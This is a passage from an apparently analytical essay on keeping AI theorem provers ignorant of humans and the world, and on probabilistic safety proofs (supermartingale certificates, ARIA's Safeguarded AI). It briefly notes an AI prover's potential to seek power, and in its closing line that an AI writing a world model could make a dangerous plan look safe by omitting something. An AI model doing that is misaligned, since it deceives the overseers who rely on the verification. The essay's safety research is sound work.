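Mathlib contains plenty of evidence of this kind. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) reports that its longest entry, once every definition is expanded, has a name ending in `exists_hom_hom_comp_eq_comp_of_locallyOfFiniteType`. Names like this combine English words and abbreviations in a regular order. The files also contain explanations in English and copyright notices with years and authors' names. Some files raise `maxHeartbeats`, a limit on the work Lean does on a proof, so a reader could infer that the library's users have limited computing power or don't want to wait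 long.

Developers can delete the comments and scramble the names. In the Natural Number Game, doing so reduced the stronger models' accuracy little or not at all. The effects of selection are harder to remove, because every training set contains some theorems and leaves out others. The selection could be purely mechanical. Chaitin's lectures, *From Philosophy to Program Size*, describe an algorithm that generates all the theorems of a formal theory in order of proof size. Nearly all the theorems on such a list would be uninteresting, such as "0 = 0 and 0 = 0".

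### Three theorems and a chooser

Suppose a prover gives equal probability to two hypotheses about its training set. Either a program drew the statements at random from a mechanical list, or something picked them for a purpose. The prover then receives the statements that there are infinitely many primes, that the square root of 2 is irrational and that every bounded increasing sequence of real numbers converges. If each is ten times as likely to come from a purposeful chooser, and the three picks are independent, the odds become

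$$1 \times 10 \times 10 \times 10 = 1{,}000 \text{ to } 1$$

The probability of a chooser is now about 0.999, assuming the three statements are independent. If the second and third were trivial variants of the first, and any process that produced the first would have produced them too, the odds would be only 10 to 1.

This is strong evidence that there is a chooser but says very little about what it is. Suppose the prover had divided the chooser's probability equally between human mathematicians and a program that looks for short statements with long proofs, and that both were equally likely to pick these three theorems:

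| Source | Prior | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random draws from a list | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Human mathematicians | 0.25 | 0.4995 |
| A program that looks for long proofs | 0.25 | 0.4995 |

People and the program are still equally likely to be the source. Cautious scientists in Yudkowsky's story make a similar point about the flickering stars, warning that the word "message" "presumes a great deal more about the cause behind it".

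Readers of the story argued about whether an AI could infer human psychology from a video of a falling rock. One thought the video was equally likely to come from many different alien species. Another replied that it would reveal a lot, such as that its makers see in three colours, because the camera records red, green and blue. The first answered that such clues would still fit many kinds of minds, which seems right for a short video.

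A library is much larger, and small differences add up. If each of 1,000 independent theorems were only 1% more likely to come from human mathematicians than from the program, the odds would be about 21,000 to 1 in favour of people. Mathlib has hundreds of thousands of entries, so the main obstacle is knowing, or guessing, what each kind of chooser would pick, rather than a shortage of data. A Solomonoff inducer starts with hypotheses about this, but a real prover would have to get them from its training.

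### What the selection shows about people

Mathlib's structure gives some idea of what a prover could find. Aksenov and colleagues describe human mathematics as a vanishingly small part of all valid deductions, set apart by how well nested definitions compress it. They measured the length of each Mathlib entry as written and after expanding every defined term down to the most basic symbols. The expanded length roughly doubles with each layer of definitions and reaches about $10^{104}$ symbols, while the written length stays about the same.

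Short entries suggest an author with a small working memory. *Post-human mathematics* (2013) explains that people write mathematics in units of a few lines because their memory is limited and they make mistakes, whereas a computer could handle a unit of 100,000 pages. But the nesting would only let a prover infer that whoever chose the theorems has limited resources, not that they are human. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) argues that even AI agents a billion times faster than people will have to keep to compressible mathematics, because they couldn't deal with proofs $10^{100}$ steps long either.

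The choice of axioms and definitions provides further clues. Venkatesh, in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, quotes the mathematician Edward Huntington, who observed that axioms determine the answer to a question but don't require anyone to ask it. Huntington considered the choice of axioms a matter of human will too. In the early 1900s, he and others defined groups by three, four or five axioms. Much later, William McCune used a computer to prove that a single equation is enough:

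$$x\cdot\big(y\cdot(((z\cdot z^{-1})\cdot(u\cdot y)^{-1})\cdot x)\big)^{-1} = u$$

Venkatesh says he could never use this definition in his course. A library built on it would contain the same theorems about groups, but a reader would form a very different idea of its authors.

Venkatesh found a similar contrast in proofs when he compared his own solution of a competition problem with AlphaProof's. He worked with remainders after division by one prime at a time, which let him use most of ordinary school algebra. AlphaProof used remainders after division by $ab+1$, where $a$ and $b$ are the unknown numbers in the problem. This handles all the relevant primes at once, but people find it less natural because division doesn't always work with these remainders. A large collection of human proofs therefore contains evidence about which steps people find easy.

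Some clues concern a community's tastes. *Sloane's Gap* (2011) examines how often each whole number appears in Neil Sloane's On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Simple numbers appear more often, as expected, but the counts also fall into two bands with a gap between them. It attributes the gap to mathematicians' extra interest in numbers with certain properties. This explanation is plausible but has not been demonstrated, and a reader could reach it only after working out how often each number would appear if only simplicity mattered.

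Whether a prover would learn any of this depends on its training task. A network trained to predict a library's text predicts better if it learns the writers' habits. A network that is given one statement at a time and rewarded for proving it benefits less from learning such habits, but still benefits somewhat. If people usually pose problems that are true and have fairly short proofs, the network gets more reward by searching as though the next problem is also true and has a fairly short proof.

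### Problems the prover sets itself

Training on self-generated problems removes most of this evidence. In Minimo, the agent that starts with only axioms, the network and the program that trains it select the conjectures used for training, so human mathematicians don't choose the problems.

The data-processing inequality, a result from information theory, makes the comparison more exact. If a program generates problems from its code, some axioms and random numbers, the problems can't contain more information about people than the code and axioms do. Choosing one set of axioms from a million equally likely ones conveys at most 20 bits. Choosing 200,000 library entries, each from a million candidates, could convey up to 4 million bits, about as much data as the first grid in Yudkowsky's story. Only a small part of that would concern the authors' psychology, but the difference is still large.

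Even so, the designers leave some traces, such as the choice to give Minimo axioms for subjects people care about. Designers who want more interesting problems may leave more. Aksenov and colleagues suggest steering AI agents towards short statements with very long proofs, and towards results that support many other valuable ones. A program could calculate both properties from its own theorems, without human examples. But if the designers tuned these measures to favour the parts of Mathlib that mathematicians like best, human taste would influence the problems again.

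## A safety proof that contains probabilities

Letting a prover set its own problems removes most clues about people, but developers still have to decide whether those problems should include probability. If they left it out, a pure mathematician would lose one field and some useful tools, such as the entropy argument for Marton's conjecture. People who want proofs that an AI system is safe would lose much more, because many of those proofs have to bound the probability of harm.

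### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of proposals under which developers would have to supply a quantitative guarantee along with an AI system, and not only test results. The guarantee has three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
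- The verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

In the formal definition, a world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because the framework covers Knightian as well as Bayesian uncertainty. Bayesian uncertainty is uncertainty that someone can express as a probability. Uncertainty is Knightian, a term named after the economist Frank Knight, when nobody has good grounds for choosing one probability over another. In that case, the model includes all the candidate distributions, and the guarantee has to hold for each of them.

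Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. At level 9, the verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. A proof that failure is impossible is the special case in which the bound is 0, and a prover without probability could handle only that case.

They also suggest using an AI agent that interacts only with a formal theorem prover. They expect the agent's ignorance of the outside world to limit its potential to seek power, but they don't propose keeping probability from it. Their training plan starts from all of the mathematical and computer science literature, which contains a lot of statistics.

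### A bound of 2 percent

Suppose a machine starts in a state called "normal". From there it moves to "warning" with probability 0.1 and otherwise stops. From "warning" it moves to "harm" with probability 0.2 and otherwise stops. "Harm" and "stopped" are permanent. To bound the probability of harm, give each state a number $V$:

| State | $V$ | Expected value of $V$ after one step |
| --- | --- | --- |
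| normal | 0.02 | 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.02 |
| warning | 0.2 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 |
| harm | 1 | 1 |
| stopped | 0 | 0 |

The proof has three steps:

1. In every row, the expected next value is no greater than the current one. The expected value after any number of steps is therefore at most the starting value, 0.02.
2. $V$ is never negative and equals 1 in "harm", so its expected value at any time is at least the probability that the machine is in "harm" at that time.
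3. That probability is therefore at most 0.02 at every step. Since "harm" is permanent, the probability that the machine ever gets there is also at most 0.02.

A supermartingale is a sequence whose expected next value, given the past, never exceeds its current value. (The conditional probabilities in Mathlib's disintegration proof form a martingale, for which the two are equal.) The function $V$ is a supermartingale certificate. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) uses a different scale, on which the certificate is at most 1 at the start and at least $1/(1-p)$ in every unsafe state, where $p$ is the required probability of safety. For $p = 0.98$, $1/(1-p)$ is 50, so multiplying the values in the table by 50 gives a certificate on that scale.

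In this example, multiplying 0.1 by 0.2 would have given the same answer. The method is more useful when the machine can return to earlier states. Suppose it goes from "warning" back to "normal" instead of stopping. It can now pass through "warning" any number of times, but the values 0.022 for "normal" and 0.22 for "warning" still satisfy both inequalities, so the probability of harm is at most 2.2%. If the machine also stays in "normal" where it used to stop, it never stops and harm is eventually certain, so no certificate can give the starting state a value below 1.

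### When the probabilities are uncertain

Suppose we know only that the probability $q$ of moving from "warning" to "harm" in the original machine is between 0.1 and 0.3. Someone with Bayesian uncertainty who considers 0.1 and 0.3 equally likely can use the average, 0.2, and still get a bound of 2% for a single run. With Knightian uncertainty, the proof must cover every value of $q$, including 0.3, so the bound rises to 3%.

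Mallik and Žikelić let the certificate depend on the unknown quantity. In this example, $V = q$ for "warning" and $V = 0.1q$ for "normal" prove a separate bound for each $q$. Their method also applies to systems with continuous states, such as positions or temperatures, where the certificate's values can't be listed in a table. A program represents the certificate as a polynomial with unknown coefficients, turns the conditions into polynomial inequalities, and passes these to a standard solver.

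The method doesn't yet scale well. The tests used a point moving along a line, with at most two unknown parameters. In one version, neither of two solvers could classify 87.5% of the parameter values as safe or unsafe within 15 minutes.

One of the printed examples also shows why someone should check certificates separately. The point starts between 2 and 3, and the certificate is supposed to show that it stays at or below 90 with probability at least 0.1, whatever actions the controller takes. But in the system as printed, the controller can choose an action that moves the point up by an average of 0.1 to 0.225 per step. The certificate increases with position, so its expected value also increases, which breaks the main condition. With that action, the point would pass 90 more than 99% of the time. The system's description probably contains a misprint, but a small program that checked the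 inequalities against it would have found the mismatch.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) applies such bounds to AI agents whose security policies depend on unreliable components, such as detectors of personal information. Two detectors that each miss 10% of cases will both miss the same case 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail together. The paper's upper bounds hold however the errors are correlated.

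These bounds are only as good as the probabilities in the model. *AI Harness* (2026) requires a justification from outside the proof for each failure probability, and a frequency from one finite experiment isn't enough. It treats a failure missing from the model, such as a jump straight from "normal" to "harm", as an error in the specification. Small errors also accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, a property proved for $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error rate of one in 10,000, this lower bound falls to about 37% after 10,000 steps.

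### Where the work stands

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds much of this research through Safeguarded AI, a programme with £59 million in funding according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The programme originally planned to pay for a specialized AI system that would write models and proofs. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the programme dropped this plan because David Dalrymple, then its director, expected general-purpose AI models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway.

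Ammann set out the current plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The plan moves £18 million from that work into mathematical tools and starts with cybersecurity. Ammann also considers it less likely that countries will agree in time to use powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper". Probability remains central to the tools, which should handle both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. One of the intended specifications is an upper bound on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, and the possible certificates include a type of supermartingale.

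This programme's tools are for general-purpose models, which know a great deal about the world, so it doesn't depend on the prover being ignorant. The programme may also be too slow to matter for the most capable systems. According to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, Dalrymple has said that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable probably won't arrive in time.

### Three ways to withhold probability

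Developers who still want an ignorant prover could leave out probability, rename it, or convert each safety problem into arithmetic before giving it to the prover.

Leaving probabilities out would work for some software. Mallik and Žikelić point out that non-probabilistic certificates can prove that a system never enters an unsafe state. ARIA's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall, and a rule such as "never forward a message without a valid signature" contains no probabilities. (The security of the signature does involve probabilities, since an attacker might guess the key.) But the prover would have nothing useful to prove about the machine in the example, because harm is possible and a proof without probabilities can't distinguish a 2% risk from a 98% risk.

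It would also be hard to keep probability theory out of the prover. Under Kolmogorov's axioms, a probability is a measure with total 1, so a prover that knows measure theory can rebuild probability with one definition. Bayes' theorem then follows from writing the measure of an intersection in two ways. Developers could remove measure theory too, but much of modern analysis depends on it, and the prover could still handle probabilities over finitely many outcomes using only fractions. Rebuilding the theory would help the prover when it is asked for bounds on risk.

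A program could easily replace "probability" and "posterior" with random strings throughout the library, and Li's experiment with the Natural Number Game suggests that a strong prover would perform nearly as well. This would remove the clues in the English words, but the library would still contain all the theorems about inference.

The supermartingale argument makes the arithmetic option possible. People prove once, for all systems of a certain kind, that a function satisfying the conditions bounds the probability of harm. For the machine in the example, the prover then needs only two non-negative numbers with

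$$x \ge 0.1y, \qquad y \ge 0.2, \qquad x \le 0.02$$

The answer is $x = 0.02$ and $y = 0.2$, and checking it takes one multiplication and three comparisons. An ordinary program for linear inequalities could find it, so the prover would be useful mainly for large or continuous systems. Ammann expects AI to train neural networks as certificates for such systems.

The prover would practise algebra and search, but not learning from evidence which model is right. Still, $x$ and $y$ are the probabilities of harm from "normal" and from "warning", so they are forecasts. A prover that solves many such problems practises working out what a given model implies, which is part of planning.

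This option takes more human work than the others. Each new type of specification needs its own general theorem, and people are still finding these theorems. *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* (2025) introduces certificates for properties of endless runs, such as "every request eventually gets an answer", and proves that they cover cases an earlier kind could not. People also have to trust the program that translates a safety problem into inequalities. Failing to find a certificate doesn't show that the system is unsafe, because the prover's search may have been too narrow.

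| Option | Cost | What it hides | What the prover still has |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave out probability | Only proofs that harm is impossible | Theorems about inference | The means to rebuild them |
| Rename it | Almost nothing | Clues in English words | Every theorem about inference |
| Reduce tasks to arithmetic | General theorems and a trusted translation | Theorems about inference, and what the numbers stand for | The numbers and structure of the world model |

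The arithmetic option looks best for safety proofs because it keeps the bounds on risk while removing the theorems about inference from the prover's work. The last column of the table shows its main weakness.

### Facts in the problem statement

A safety problem includes a world model, so people give the prover facts about the world when they use it, even if its training contained none. The number of facts depends on the task. In examples from Dalrymple and colleagues, translating a program from one language to another requires only constraints on its inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. A medical system requires a model of the human body and of the environmental causes of disease. A self-driving car requires models of other road users, including people's preferences and objectives.

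A prover can benefit from a world model without having inference machinery. Networks such as TabICLv2 have to find the pattern in a table of examples, but a world model contains the pattern explicitly, with the probabilities filled in. Developers could keep all of statistics out of the training set and then give the prover a detailed account of human behaviour as part of its first real task.

Turning the model into inequalities removes the variable labels but leaves the structure. One of the Oxford projects aims to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries across Britain's power grid. A realistic model would probably have to include when people charge their cars and heat their homes. Even without labels, the inequalities could contain a daily cycle and a difference between five days of the week and the other two.

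A prover learns less about the world from a vaguer world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model should often specify a set of things a person might do, without saying how likely each one is, because an accurate model of human behaviour would be too complex for people to understand and would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. A prover would learn little about pedestrians from the assumption that they may move in any direction at up to three metres per second, and much more from a model that predicts when they will step into the road. However, the vaguer model leads to a weaker guarantee or a more cautious car, since the proof must cover pedestrians who behave as badly as the model allows.

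Developers can also split a proof into parts. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend proving properties of each component separately because this makes large systems manageable. If a fresh copy of the prover handled each part and kept nothing afterwards, no copy would receive the whole world model.

Someone still has to write that world model, and people may not be able to do so by hand for a city or an economy. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes having a language model write it as a probabilistic program. A conventional verifier would check the program against the specification and return any counterexamples, and the language model would then revise the program and resubmit it. Only the AI writing the model would need to know about the world, and it could make a dangerous plan look safe by leaving something out.
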